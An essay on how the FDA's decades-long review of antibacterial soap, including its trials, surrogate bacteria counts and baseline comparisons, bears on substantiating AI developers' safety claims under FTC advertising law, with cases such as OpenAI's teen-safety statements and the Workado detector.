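# Evidence for AI developers' safety claims: the antibacterial soap precedent and the case for baseline comparisons

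## The antibacterial soap case from 1974 to 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers advertise safety properties, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests or that a second system monitors it and catches misconduct. Should they have to show that such a property beats a baseline, meaning that people are safer with it than without it? American regulators have faced a similar question over antibacterial soap, which is soap or body wash with an added chemical that kills bacteria. Many people bought it believing it protected them from illness better than plain soap, but controlled trials had not shown this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such soap as a drug, published its first notice on it in 1974, ruled against most of the antibacterial ingredients in 2016, and by late 2026 had announced no decision on three of them.

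A baseline is what a tester compares a product with to find out what the product adds, such as plain soap or the same AI model without its safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that a developer adds to a model or service to prevent harmful use or behaviour. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines. A monitor is a system or a person that checks a model's activity and flags misconduct. Developers report their tests of safeguards, refusals and monitors in a system card, a document published with a new model. An outcome measure is the result people care about, such as infections or completed harmful acts, while a surrogate measure is something easier to count that stands in for it, such as bacteria on the hands. Substantiation is the evidence that an advertiser must hold before making a factual claim.

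### Three decades of drafts

The FDA normally approves drugs one at a time. In 1972 it began the Over-the-Counter Drug Review for drugs already sold without a prescription. For these, it writes a single regulation, called a "monograph", for a whole class of products. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2013), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, Judge Pooler compared a monograph to a recipe. A monograph lists the active ingredients that the FDA accepts as safe and effective for a given use, along with the conditions that apply. A manufacturer who follows it does not need individual approval. The FDA leaves out an ingredient if it finds the ingredient unsafe or ineffective, or if there is not enough data to tell.

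For soap the procedure opened on 13 September 1974, with a notice that covered seven uses of germ-killing products, from surgical scrubs to "antimicrobial soap", and carried the recommendations of an advisory panel. The FDA published a draft monograph in January 1978 that included proposed tests of effectiveness. It published another in June 1994. The 1994 draft was in one respect kinder to the manufacturers: the agency now recognised a need for antibacterial cleansing products in the home, to help stop germs passing from one person to another, and proposed a new category for them. (The dates come from the FDA's *Safety and Effectiveness of Consumer Antiseptics* (2016), the final rule that eventually closed most of the file.)

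Both drafts would have excluded triclosan, which became the standard ingredient of liquid antibacterial soap. The FDA had not determined that triclosan was safe and effective for any use. But the drafts were not binding, and the FDA finalised neither.

Meanwhile, the market grew. *Safety and Effectiveness of Consumer Antiseptics*, FDA's impact analysis for the final rule of the same name, cites an estimate that the number of antibacterial products sold to the public rose from a few dozen in the mid-1990s to over 700 within a few years. It also cites a survey of chain stores, grocers and websites in which physicians found triclosan or its bar-soap counterpart, triclocarban, in 76 percent of liquid soaps and 29 percent of bars. The analysis acknowledges that the 1994 draft had not anticipated growth on this scale.

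In October 2005 the FDA put the products before its Nonprescription Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The members voted 11 to 1 that the washes offered no added benefit, according to The Vindicator's *Antibacterial claims won't wash*. *FDA questions consumer use of antimicrobial soap* (Elliott, 2005) quotes the chairman, Alastair Wood, as saying, "What matters is whether they reduce the incidence of infection." Two trade associations representing manufacturers replied that antibacterial products were proven to control the risks of exposure to possibly harmful organisms, and so gave consumers "a valuable extra measure of protection". The two sides were hardly contradicting each other, since Wood was talking about people falling ill and the associations were talking about contact with germs.

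The committee urged the FDA to study the products' risks and benefits but did not recommend any particular action against them. The FDA usually follows its committees' advice, but it took eight years to turn this committee's view into a proposed rule, and by then it was under a court order.

### The lawsuit and the consent decree

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the FDA in July 2010 for unreasonable delay. The FDA first argued that the NRDC had no standing, meaning that no member had an injury that entitled the group to sue, and a district judge agreed. In March 2013 the appeals court revived the triclosan half of the case. It relied on one NRDC member, a veterinary technician named Diana Owens, who washed her hands more than fifty times a working day with the triclosan soap her clinic supplied. The judges counted frequent exposure to a potentially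 dangerous product as an injury, so they did not have to find that triclosan harms people. The triclocarban half failed because the NRDC had no such witness for it.

The NRDC had standing to bring the suit that finally forced a decision because of triclosan's possible harm to health, not because the soap might have no added benefit. If triclosan had been useless but plainly harmless, the NRDC would have needed another theory of injury, and it isn't obvious that it had one.

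Charles Ganley, an FDA director, told the court that the delay was due to new data that kept raising concerns the agency had to evaluate: that the chemicals might disrupt hormones, that they might help bacteria resist antibiotics, and that people were absorbing more of them than before. These concerns are serious, but most arose after 1994 and do little to explain the previous sixteen years.

The two sides settled through a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enters as an order, and the FDA accepted a timetable on 21 November 2013. *FDA Enters Into Consent Decree* (Karst, 2013) lists the terms: a proposed rule on consumer hand washes by 16 December 2013, a final rule by 15 September 2016, and progress reports to the court and the NRDC every six months until the work was done. The decree covered only triclosan, though Karst thought it highly unlikely that the agency would stop there.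 NRDC (2013) counted 35 years since the 1978 draft.

The FDA met its deadlines, releasing the proposal on the day it was due and publishing it a day later, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Proposes to Require New Safety and Efficacy Data for Consumer Antiseptic* (2013). Manufacturers who wanted to keep an ingredient would have to provide new safety data and show that washing with it led to fewer infections than washing with nonantibacterial soap and water. They had a year to submit the evidence, with a possible extension.

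### What the 2016 rule covered and what it cost

Manufacturers submitted either no new evidence or too little for 19 of the 22 ingredients under review. The FDA announced its final rule on 2 September 2016, published it four days later and gave companies until 6 September 2017 to comply. It classed those 19 ingredients, including triclosan and triclocarban, as not generally recognised as safe and effective for consumer washes. A company could remove the ingredient and sell the product as plain soap, or apply for approval as a new drug and run the trials that required.

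News reports said the rule affected about 2,100 products, but sources differ on what that figure counts. The FDA's economists found 675 barcodes for washes containing triclosan or triclocarban in a year of shop sales data ending in September 2009. They multiplied by 3.1, a factor borrowed from dietary supplements, to allow for shops missing from the data. This gave roughly 2,100 barcodes, with sales of about $960 million a year. Two sizes of the same soap have two barcodes. The text of the rule gives a smaller count, over 700 products. *Antibacterial Wash Companies Have One Year to Remove 19 Banned Ingredients* (Brennan, 2016) reports that an FDA spokeswoman used 2,100 for the whole market in antiseptic washes and said the rule affected "a majority" of them. The trade news service Citeline reported that industry representatives thought the agency was overstating the effect. Their objection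 was reasonable, at least for products on sale in 2016, because many manufacturers had changed their recipes since 2009.

In the economists' analysis, companies began to drop triclosan and triclocarban after the FDA's 2013 proposal, before any ban existed. The analysis lists other possible reasons, such as changing consumer tastes and a ban that Minnesota passed in 2014, and does not separate their effects. Still, when the FDA asked for proof that the ingredients worked better than plain soap, a good part of the industry chose to remove them.

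The economists estimated the one-time cost of new labels and recipes at $106.3 million to $402.8 million, or 11 to 42 percent of one year's sales. Spread over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate, that is about $24 million a year. The only benefit they could quantify was a reduction of 2.2 million pounds a year in people's exposure to the chemicals, which they had no sound way to convert into health effects or dollars. One commenter claimed, based on expert guesses, that removing the soaps would cost the health system $38 billion in extra stomach illness. The FDA replied that removing them was unlikely to cause illness, because they had not been shown to prevent more illness than plain soap.

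The rule applied to hand and body washes that consumers rinse off with water. It did not cover hand sanitisers and wipes, hospital products, first-aid antiseptics or washes for the food industry, which the FDA was handling separately. It also could not cover goods outside the agency's remit. *Association between Urinary Triclosan and Serum Testosterone Levels in U.S. Adult Males*, a study of national health survey data, mentions toys, clothing, kitchenware and furniture as products that still contained triclosan.

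Those remaining uses were one target of *The Florence Statement on Triclosan and Triclocarban* (Halden, Lindeman and colleagues, 2017), which more than 200 scientists and medical professionals signed. The statement appeared in June 2017, nine months after the rule, and discusses the ban and its limits. It asks manufacturers to use antimicrobial chemicals only where evidence shows a health benefit, and to be more open about what their products contain. It also calls for an assessment of long-term effects on health and the environment before a chemical goes into a product. These demands are broader than the FDA's, which covered one class of washes and asked for a benefit over plain soap many years after the washes went on sale. The statement also asks for evidence of benefit in building materials and household goods.

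One of them, Arlene Blum, directs the Green Science Policy Institute, an environmental research and advocacy group. She was glad that the FDA had acted on soap but had already seen a problem with the ban. In ASU News' *Scientists call for immediate halt to consumer use of 2 widespread antimicrobial*, she described going to her local drugstore and finding that most products now contained substitutes "that may be worse".

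### Why the word stayed on the bottle

Shoppers in 2026 can still buy soap marked "antibacterial", partly because the word is literally true. The 2005 committee had evidence that these products kill germs, and its members objected only to the inference that they therefore reduce illness. However, the FDA's economists wrote that the purpose of such labelling is to convey an added health benefit over plain soap. The 2016 rule addressed that implied claim through the ingredients, barring 19 chemicals but still allowing the word on any wash that contained a chemical under review.

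The default during the review, which let products be sold before a decision, mattered at least as much. A new drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. But the agency used its discretion to let older non-prescription drugs with a pending monograph stay on sale unless it had determined that they were a potential health hazard. A manufacturer therefore lost nothing while the review continued, and if the FDA eventually ruled against its product, the company would still have had decades of sales.

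The economists argued that competition made the problem worse. Trials are expensive, and a firm that paid for one would bear the whole cost and might learn that its soap was no better than plain soap. A firm that dropped the claim could lose customers to rivals who kept it. The economists called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. They concluded that the market would not produce the evidence unless a regulator required it. The record up to 2013 fits that conclusion reasonably well, although it also reflects the FDA's own slowness.

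### The three ingredients still under review

In March 2016, six months before the final rule, the FDA agreed to defer its ruling on benzalkonium chloride, benzethonium chloride and chloroxylenol. Manufacturers had asked for time to do the missing studies of safety and effectiveness. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, each deferral ran for one year, and the agency could renew it if the studies made adequate progress.

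At the time these three ingredients seemed minor. They accounted for 6 percent of the barcodes in the earlier estimate and almost none of the sales. In the 2009 data, chloroxylenol made up about 0.01 percent of the liquid antibacterial soap sold, and triclosan 99.8 percent. But once triclosan was gone, a company that wanted to keep the word "antibacterial" needed another active ingredient, and it could lawfully use any of these three. Eve Gartner of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, said in Green Science Policy Institute's *FDA Urged to Rule on Controversial Hand Soap Ingredients* (2024) that the agency's "foot-dragging" had let their use in hand soap "skyrocket". She gave no figure, but Blum's visit to the drugstore supports her claim. So does *AB 916* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Environmental Safety and Toxic Materials, which presents the three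 as the ingredients to expect in soap labeled "antibacterial".

The FDA's public list of its letters to the companies partly shows what happened to the studies. In April 2017 the agency commented on two draft plans from the American Cleaning Institute, the soap makers' trade association. One was for a study that would compare illness in people who washed with plain soap and people who washed with antibacterial soap before swallowing a diarrhoea-causing strain of *E. coli*. This is the comparison the 2013 proposal called for. The completed reports listed in 2018 and 2019 are all laboratory tests of how well the chemicals kill microbes or inhibit their growth. The last letter on the list dates from November 2020.

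Since then almost no information has become public, partly for legal reasons. The CARES Act, a pandemic relief law of March 2020, also reformed the monograph system and keeps whatever a company submits in such a proceeding confidential until the FDA issues a final order. The agency says on the same page that the lack of updates reflects this change and that its work continues. In late September 2026 the page still showed no decision on the three ingredients. An outsider cannot tell from it whether the infection studies are finished, under way or abandoned.

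The manufacturers say they are working on the studies. In testimony to Congress in April 2025, the American Cleaning Institute (2025) described a multi-year effort that costs millions of dollars and that only a fraction of the industry pays for. Every company that sells the ingredients will benefit from the data, including those that contributed nothing. The institute calls this a "free rider" problem. It asked for lower regulatory fees for firms that take part, a way to make the others share the cost, and an exclusive sales period at least as long as the present one. It also wanted quicker, less formal answers from the FDA about what the studies must contain.

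The critics see one extension after another. In a letter to the FDA signed by more than 40 organisations, Green Science Policy Institute (2024) traced the companies' last public progress report to July 2020. The FDA had asked for an update by October 2021, but in the file for that month the signatories found a set of slides from a meeting with GOJO, a maker of hand sanitiser, all withheld as confidential business information. The agency's regulatory agenda for spring 2024 did not mention consumer washes. The signatories asked the FDA to open the file, and suggested that eight years without proof may be a sign that the ingredients are neither safe nor effective.

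That last inference is shaky, since outsiders can't tell a confidential trial from one that never happened. The free-rider complaint is more credible, if only because the FDA's economists had described much the same problem in 2016. But it better explains why few companies pay for studies than why the studies those few agreed to do in 2016 were still unfinished in 2025. Both accounts are compatible with a simpler one, in which the ingredients stay on sale while the question is open and nobody who could settle it is in a hurry to do so.

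Other authorities have tried to restrict the ingredients without waiting for the FDA. The European Union no longer allows benzalkonium chloride and benzethonium chloride in consumer hand and body washes, according to the California committee's analysis. The California bill would have banned all three ingredients from such products starting in 2028. LegiScan's *CA AB916* (2025) records that the bill passed that committee by five votes to two in March 2025 and died on 31 January 2026. Industry groups had argued that federal law overrides a state ban because the ingredients are lawfully marketed drugs. ISSA's *Industry Coalition Successfully Advocates Against California's Antimicrobial Soap Ban*, from a cleaning-industry association, presents that argument as one reason the campaign against the bill succeeded. The ingredients are lawfully marketed because the FDA has not yet decided whether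 they are safe and effective.

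## What the soap trials compared and what they found

Most of the evidence on whether antibacterial soap prevents illness comes from three household trials run in Karachi and New York before 2005. None found a significant advantage over plain soap. In *Consumer Antibacterial Soaps*, Aiello, Larson and Levy (2007) reviewed these trials and the laboratory work. They searched for research published between 1980 and mid-2006 that compared soap containing triclosan or triclocarban with plain soap outside hospitals, and found four papers on illness and nine on bacteria left on the hands.

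### Three trials in four papers

The review counts four trials, but two of these are the same trial reported in separate papers. Luby, Agboatwalla and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Intensive Handwashing Promotion on Childhood Diarrhea in High-Risk Communities*, followed 906 households in Karachi's squatter settlements from April 2002 to April 2003. They randomly chose 25 neighbourhoods for a handwashing campaign and left 11 to continue as usual. In the campaign neighbourhoods, they gave 300 households soap with 1.2 percent triclocarban and another 300 the same soap without it. Both soaps were white bars in plain wrappers, and neither the families nor the field workers who visited every week knew which was which.

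Children in the antibacterial group had 2.02 new episodes of diarrhoea per 100 person-weeks, compared with 1.91 in the plain-soap group and about 4 in the neighbourhoods without a campaign. Plain soap and weekly encouragement had cut diarrhoea by 53 percent. If the researchers had compared antibacterial soap only with usual habits, a manufacturer could have truthfully advertised that families who received it had half as much diarrhoea. One author worked for Procter & Gamble, a soap maker. The second paper covered other illnesses, including coughs, pneumonia and impetigo, a bacterial skin infection. For each of these, Aiello and colleagues reported a relative risk (the rate with antibacterial soap divided by the rate with plain soap) of about 1.

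Luby had already led a smaller Karachi trial on impetigo alone, *The effect of antibacterial soap on impetigo incidence, Karachi, Pakistan* (2002). In that trial, 81 households received triclocarban soap, 81 received an identical-looking placebo soap, and 79 in a nearby neighbourhood kept to their usual habits. Children in the triclocarban group had 23 percent less impetigo than those in the placebo group (p = 0.28) and 43 percent less than those in the nearby neighbourhood (p = 0.02). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. According to the abstract, routine use of the soap "was associated with a reduced incidence of impetigo". The reduction was statistically significant only in the comparison with the nearby neighbourhood,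 which can't separate the effect of the triclocarban from the effect of the soap itself.

Elaine Larson, one of the review's authors, led the New York trial, *Effect of antibacterial home cleaning and handwashing products on infectious disease symptoms* (2004). The double-blind trial enrolled 238 households in northern Manhattan, with 1,178 members. For 48 weeks, half the households used triclosan hand soap, a disinfectant surface cleaner and a laundry detergent with oxygenated bleach, while the other half used similar products without the antibacterial ingredients. Every month the researchers weighed what was left and checked the home for other products. The relative risk of symptoms was 0.96. Because all three products differed between the groups, the researchers could not have attributed a benefit to triclosan even if they had found one. The FDA nevertheless considered this trial and the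 larger Karachi one the best available.

### How large a benefit the trials could have missed

Aiello and colleagues write in their abstract that triclosan soaps "were no more effective than plain soap", but later in the article they write that an added benefit "has not been shown". The second wording is the accurate one. It describes the state of the evidence, and it would be true even if nobody had ever run a trial. Saying that the soaps are no better is a claim about the soaps themselves, which needs evidence of its own.

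The trials' 95 percent confidence intervals, which give the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, show how much the two claims differ. The New York trial's interval ran from 0.82 to 1.12, so antibacterial products might have reduced symptoms by 18 percent or increased them by 12 percent. Plenty of parents would pay a little extra for an 18 percent reduction. The 2002 impetigo trial found a relative risk of 0.77, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.24. It was too small to rule out either a halving of impetigo or a modest increase.

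To establish "no better", researchers would have to decide in advance on the smallest benefit worth having and then produce a confidence interval that excludes it. The New York trial would rule out a 25 percent reduction but the impetigo trial would not, and neither trial would rule out a 10 percent reduction.

The best reason to doubt the 23 percent reduction in impetigo is the later Karachi trial, which compared nearly four times as many households and found almost no difference between antibacterial and plain soap. Aiello and colleagues warned that even this trial might have been too small to detect a difference. They also had to calculate the comparison between the two soaps themselves, and couldn't adjust for the tendency of people who live close together to fall ill together. But the differences were tiny, and for some symptoms plain soap did better.

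Most of the symptoms in New York were runny noses, sore throats and coughs, which viruses often cause, and triclosan works less well on viruses than on bacteria. Nobody took samples to identify the germs. According to The Tan Sheet's *Antibacterial study*, Larson's team said their results did not "preclude the potential contribution of these products in reducing symptoms of bacterial diseases". Impetigo is a fairer test because a virus is unlikely to cause it, but the soap did not clearly help there either. The review found no trials in elderly people or people with weak immune systems.

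A later trial offers some support for the manufacturers. Ley, Sundaram and colleagues (2018), in *Triclosan and triclocarban exposure, infectious disease symptoms and antibiotic prescription in infants*, randomly assigned 154 pregnant women in the San Francisco Bay Area to household wash products and toothpaste with or without the two chemicals, and followed their babies for a year. The mothers' weekly reports of illness did not differ between the groups (p = 0.88), but medical records showed that doctors had prescribed antibiotics for possible or definite bacterial infections at 12 of 152 visits in the antibacterial group and 31 of 187 in the other group (p = 0.02). The researchers took this as a sign of a benefit against bacterial infection, and added that the FDA's ban had made further study impractical.

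This is probably the most favourable finding from any of the trials that counted illness, and it is weak. Antibiotic use was a secondary outcome, and the families knew which products they had. The 339 visits came from only 93 babies, so they carry less information than 339 separate babies would. The share of babies who received at least one prescription was 23 percent against 34 percent, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.26), and the mothers' own reports of antibiotic use were almost identical in the two groups. (Mothers often mistook painkillers for antibiotics, so those reports don't settle much.)

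On the other hand, the trial could have missed a real benefit because its baseline was contaminated. Of the mothers tested in the group without triclosan, 86 percent had it in their urine anyway, so Ley's team was comparing more exposure with less.

### Counting bacteria instead of infections

In five of the nine hand studies in the 2007 review, triclosan soap removed significantly more bacteria than plain soap. But four of those five used soap with at least 1 percent triclosan, while the liquid soaps in shops mostly contained 0.1 to 0.45 percent. The fifth used 0.3 percent and found a difference only when volunteers washed 18 times a day, for 30 seconds each time, five days in a row. After a year of ordinary use in the New York households, caregivers in the two groups had nearly the same number of bacteria on their hands.

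*A Meta-Analysis of the Published Literature on the Effectiveness of Antimicrobial Soaps* (Montville and Schaffner, 2011) pooled 374 observations from 25 publications and found a more favourable result. Microbiologists measure reductions in bacteria in powers of ten, or "logs", so a one-log reduction removes 90 percent of the bacteria and a two-log reduction removes 99 percent. In *FDA CDER wants to know if antimicrobial soaps are effective*, a reply to the FDA, Schaffner put the advantage of antimicrobial soap at about half a log, which would leave roughly a third as many bacteria as plain soap does. He called the difference small but said it was consistent and statistically significant for every ingredient with more than 20 observations, including triclosan.

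The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Aiello and colleagues counted how many studies reached significance, and small studies often miss a real difference that pooling their data would reveal. Some of the nine studies had very few subjects, and one had only seven men. Montville and Schaffner also included stronger ingredients such as chlorhexidine, a hospital antiseptic. The half-log advantage is probably real, at least for some soaps under some conditions, but the meta-analysis did not address whether it prevents illness. The Personal Care Products Council's *Study*, a trade association's announcement of the result, nonetheless quotes the researchers as finding antimicrobial soap "consistently and statistically always more effective", where "effective" meant removing bacteria.

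Supporters of the soap tried to connect bacteria to illness. In one study that the manufacturers' side submitted to the FDA, volunteers with contaminated hands washed with triclosan soap or plain soap and then handled balls of melon. The researchers counted the bacteria that reached the melon. They then estimated how many people would fall ill from eating the melon, based on older experiments in which people had swallowed known doses of *Shigella flexneri*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Schaffner and others later added a more formal risk model.

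The FDA found problems at most of these steps. The method of contaminating the hands missed the area under the fingernails, where many bacteria survive. The swallowing experiments were small and inconsistent, and the same dose made 33 percent of people ill in one and 86 percent in another. Most used high doses, so the estimate for the low doses on a piece of melon depended on which statistical curve the researchers chose. In 2016 the FDA accepted that such models help in exploring risks but said it had found no case in which one served as direct proof that a drug works. Better data could answer some of these complaints, but the model would still be calculating how many infections the soap prevents, when the dispute was over whether it prevents any.

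### What the FDA asked manufacturers to show

The test the FDA settled on has at least two groups. One uses the finished soap, and the other uses its vehicle, the same soap without the active ingredient. Researchers count infections in both, and the antibacterial group must have fewer, with a p-value below 0.05. Manufacturers had complained that they couldn't test an ingredient by itself because a soap's acidity and other chemicals affect how well the ingredient works. The FDA agreed and said it had never wanted the ingredient tested alone. A vehicle control accounts for these effects because everything else in the soap is present in both groups. The Karachi trials had already done this with their matching bars.

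A p-value threshold does not set a minimum size for the benefit. In a trial with enough households, a soap that prevented one infection in a hundred could pass. The FDA's general regulations require "clinically significant relief", but the rule gives no figure for soap.

One of the manufacturers' own studies shows why a soap needs to be compared with its vehicle, the same soap without the antiseptic. Under the FDA's 1994 draft, a soap passed if it reduced bacteria by two logs after the first wash and three logs after the eleventh. A soap with 0.7 percent triclocarban met both standards, but its advantage over the vehicle was less than half a log after the first wash and just over one log after the eleventh. The vehicle must therefore have removed about 97 percent of the bacteria in the first wash, and without the comparison that reduction would have been attributed to triclocarban. According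 to the FDA, this was the only submitted study of its kind with adequate controls. Most of the others tested a finished product without an adequate comparison to its vehicle, and many did not document that they had neutralised the antiseptic left on the skin, which can keep killing bacteria after the rinse and inflate the result.

The FDA had proposed counting bacteria in 1978 and again in 1994. It gave two reasons for changing its mind. First, no data linked a given reduction in bacteria to a given reduction in infections, so the count was an unvalidated surrogate. Second, new concerns about hormones and bacterial resistance meant the FDA now had to weigh a possible risk against a proven benefit. The second reason explains the timing better, since the link between counts and infections was just as uncertain in 1994.

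Yet the FDA kept the same surrogate for other products. For hospital antiseptics, it continued to propose laboratory tests and bacteria counts, because giving patients a product without the antiseptic could expose them to serious infections. For rubs that people use without water, such as hand sanitiser, it proposed in 2016 to require laboratory data and studies showing specified reductions in bacteria.

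The hospital exception makes sense because a better test would put patients at risk, but that doesn't make the surrogate more reliable. The argument for rubs is weaker. The FDA pointed out that people use rubs when soap and water are unavailable, so plain soap is the wrong baseline. That is a good reason to compare rubs with something else, but it doesn't explain why researchers should count bacteria instead of infections.

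### The dispute over feasibility

A coalition of manufacturers' trade groups argued that trials with infections as the outcome were too expensive and too hard to interpret. People wash for different lengths of time, use different amounts of soap and use other products when they leave the house. Infections also vary in type and severity, and bacterial infections are uncommon in the United States. The FDA replied that every clinical trial has complications like these, and that the larger Karachi trial and the New York trial had shown such studies were possible. It added that if a well-designed trial found no benefit, the most likely explanation was that healthy people at low risk of infection do not benefit meaningfully.

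Random assignment spreads differences in washing habits across the two groups, so they shouldn't bias the result. But those differences add noise, and when people use other soaps at work, as happened in Ley's study, the two groups become more alike. Both effects make a real but small benefit harder to detect.

Judging roughly from the width of the New York trial's confidence interval, a trial of that size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of 20 percent. To detect a 10 percent reduction as reliably with the same design, researchers would need four or five times as many households, or around a thousand. For a 5 percent reduction, they would need more than four thousand. A trial of a thousand households looks affordable for the industry, though perhaps not for a single company. The American Cleaning Institute's proposed *E. coli* study would have avoided the shortage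 of infections by causing them deliberately.

In opposing the proposed rule, the manufacturers also argued that bacteria counts had been enough for earlier drug approvals. The FDA answered that those approvals were for products used in health care, and that it had approved no consumer wash since 1994. When the manufacturers complained that other countries required less evidence, the agency conceded that its standard might be stricter than some, but its regulations require controlled clinical trials unless it grants a waiver.

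Their strongest complaint was that the FDA was demanding expensive proof of benefit because of risks that nobody had confirmed. *Antibacterial Cleaning Products and Drug Resistance*, a companion paper to the New York trial, partly supports them. It reports that a year of using antibacterial products did not significantly increase the carriage of drug-resistant bacteria on people's hands, but suggests that longer and heavier use might. The FDA agreed that resistance outside the laboratory needed more study, but held that even an uncertain risk was a reason to ask for proof of benefit when plain soap and water were available to everyone in the trial.

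## Reading a safety claim and the evidence the law already expects

Soap makers could truthfully print "antibacterial" on a bottle, though many buyers took the word to mean fewer infections. An advertisement's express claim is what it states in words, and its implied claim is what a reasonable reader takes it to mean. US law already requires advertisers to have evidence for both before they publish. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices most US advertising, has used that rule against several sellers of AI products. Broad safety promises from a leading developer are harder to test, and the main challenges to them have come from state attorneys general.

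### Taking a claim apart

A reader can work through a safety claim in four steps:

1. Write down what the words state, and then what a reasonable member of the intended audience would take the whole advertisement to mean.
2. Set aside puffery, which is praise too vague to test that few people take literally.
3. Work out what the rest promises: a level ("98 percent accurate"), an advantage ("safer than"), tests ("proven"), or some mixture.
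4. Ask what baseline a buyer would have in mind.

The first two steps follow the FTC's practice. In a letter to Congress on deception, the FTC (1983) said it reads an advertisement as a whole and from the viewpoint of the people the ad targets. If reasonable readers take two meanings from the ad and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one, but sellers aren't responsible for eccentric readings. In a policy statement on evidence, the FTC (1984) said it would challenge only reasonable interpretations, but it expects firms to know what those are.

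The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reproduces a LinkedIn post by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which says "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". "By default" is a factual claim that the protections are on before a parent changes any setting, and anyone with a test account could check it. "Keep teens safe" is the part that parents care about. A parent choosing an app for a child would take it seriously, so it isn't puffery. "Helps" makes the promise modest, but the post still implies that teenagers come to less harm than they otherwise would. "Otherwise" could mean with the same chatbot minus its protections, with a rival chatbot, or with no chatbot at all. Evidence that the protections are on by default would not support the claim that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe.

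OpenAI is often more exact about what its products can do. In July 2025 it wrote that its ChatGPT agent surpassed human performance by a significant margin on "realistic data science tasks." Even a reader who doubts the test knows the task and the baseline.

A company's reply to a lawsuit often contains the same kind of wording as an advertisement. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that "many other AI products lack", according to the news report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). "Industry-leading" alone might pass as puffery, but the remark about other products makes it a claim of advantage, with rival chatbots as the baseline. A count of parental controls in each product would support the literal words, but it would only be a surrogate for whether fewer teenagers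 come to harm, which is what parents want to know. OpenAI added that "no system can be perfect", which rules out reading the statement as an absolute promise but does not indicate how often the protections fail.

System cards and technical reports usually give numbers, and these need the same care. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 stated that the model responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The claim names its baseline, but the figure is relative, so it would be equally true of a fall from 50 percent to 9 percent or from 5 percent to 0.9 percent. Because the baseline is an older model, the figure also can't separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of other changes between the two models. The same report warned that the model may give advice on committing crimes when it receives unsafe input. Specialists who read both passages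 would probably get a fair picture of the model's safety, but a parent wouldn't get one from an advertisement that said only "82 percent safer".

Puffery can be hard to tell apart from a factual claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Readers won't take "in your pocket" literally, but many might believe that the model has PhD-level expertise. Grand language does not by itself protect a company from legal action. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and alleged that the service did not live up to its claims.

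### What counts as a reasonable basis

The American rule on advance evidence dates from a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy. Pfizer had advertised that its product would anaesthetise the nerves in sunburned skin. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" before it makes such a claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, stresses that this was a large change. Courts had tolerated much puffing, and the FTC had mostly responded to complaints of falsity and fraud. Now an advertiser could break the law even with a true claim if it had no reasonable basis when it made the claim.

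The 1984 policy statement explains that an objective claim about a product also implies that the advertiser has good grounds for it. Buyers would rely less on the advertisement if they knew the advertiser was guessing. An advertiser who guesses therefore deceives them about the grounds for the claim, even if the product works.

How much evidence is enough depends on six factors from the Pfizer decision:

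- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

For an advertised refusal rate, most of these factors favour requiring strong evidence. A school that believes a false figure might drop its own precautions. Testing is also cheap compared with a soap trial, because the developer can send the same requests to the model with and without its safeguard. A claim that teenagers come to less harm is harder to test, because the harms are rare and someone would have to follow real users. Expert opinion is the weakest factor for AI. The law firm alert *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing.

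If an advertisement uses words like "tests prove", the advertiser must have those tests. For health and safety claims, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011). Recent FTC orders define this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate and reliable. A promise that a chatbot protects teenagers from self-harm looks like a safety claim in this sense, though I know of no AI case that settles the point.

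A claim that one product is "safer than" another asserts a difference between them, which a test of only one product can't show. The FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* objects to industry codes that hold comparative claims to a higher standard than other claims. Yet the order at issue in the Second Circuit's *Bristol-Myers Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1984), a case about the painkillers Bufferin and Excedrin, was stricter about comparative claims than about others. The two positions are compatible if the evidence has to match the claim.

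For the same reason, the rule does not require a baseline comparison for every safety claim. A developer that advertises that its model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests needs a sound test showing that rate. It does not need to show that its safeguard caused the refusals, unless reasonable readers take the advertisement to mean that. The FTC accepts consumer surveys as evidence of what readers understand. Anyone who wants to argue that "safe by default" implies a comparison could start by surveying a few hundred parents about what the phrase means to them.

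No one approves an advertisement in advance, and enforcement afterward is mostly private. In 1984 the FTC gave up its public, industry-wide demands for evidence, which it considered costly and of little use, and switched to private requests to individual companies. An advertiser can therefore comply without publishing its evidence. A company that lacked evidence when it advertised can't undo the violation by producing some later, but the FTC may decide not to sue if the later evidence proves the claim true.

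### The 98 percent detector

The FTC's case against Workado is the clearest application of these rules to an AI product. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that labels text as human-written or AI-generated. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised 98 or 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool had learned from blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. It aimed the tool mainly at marketers, students and other writers, and from September 2023 to August 2024 charged $49 a month for unlimited use. One passage on its website presented false alarms as a selling point: "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

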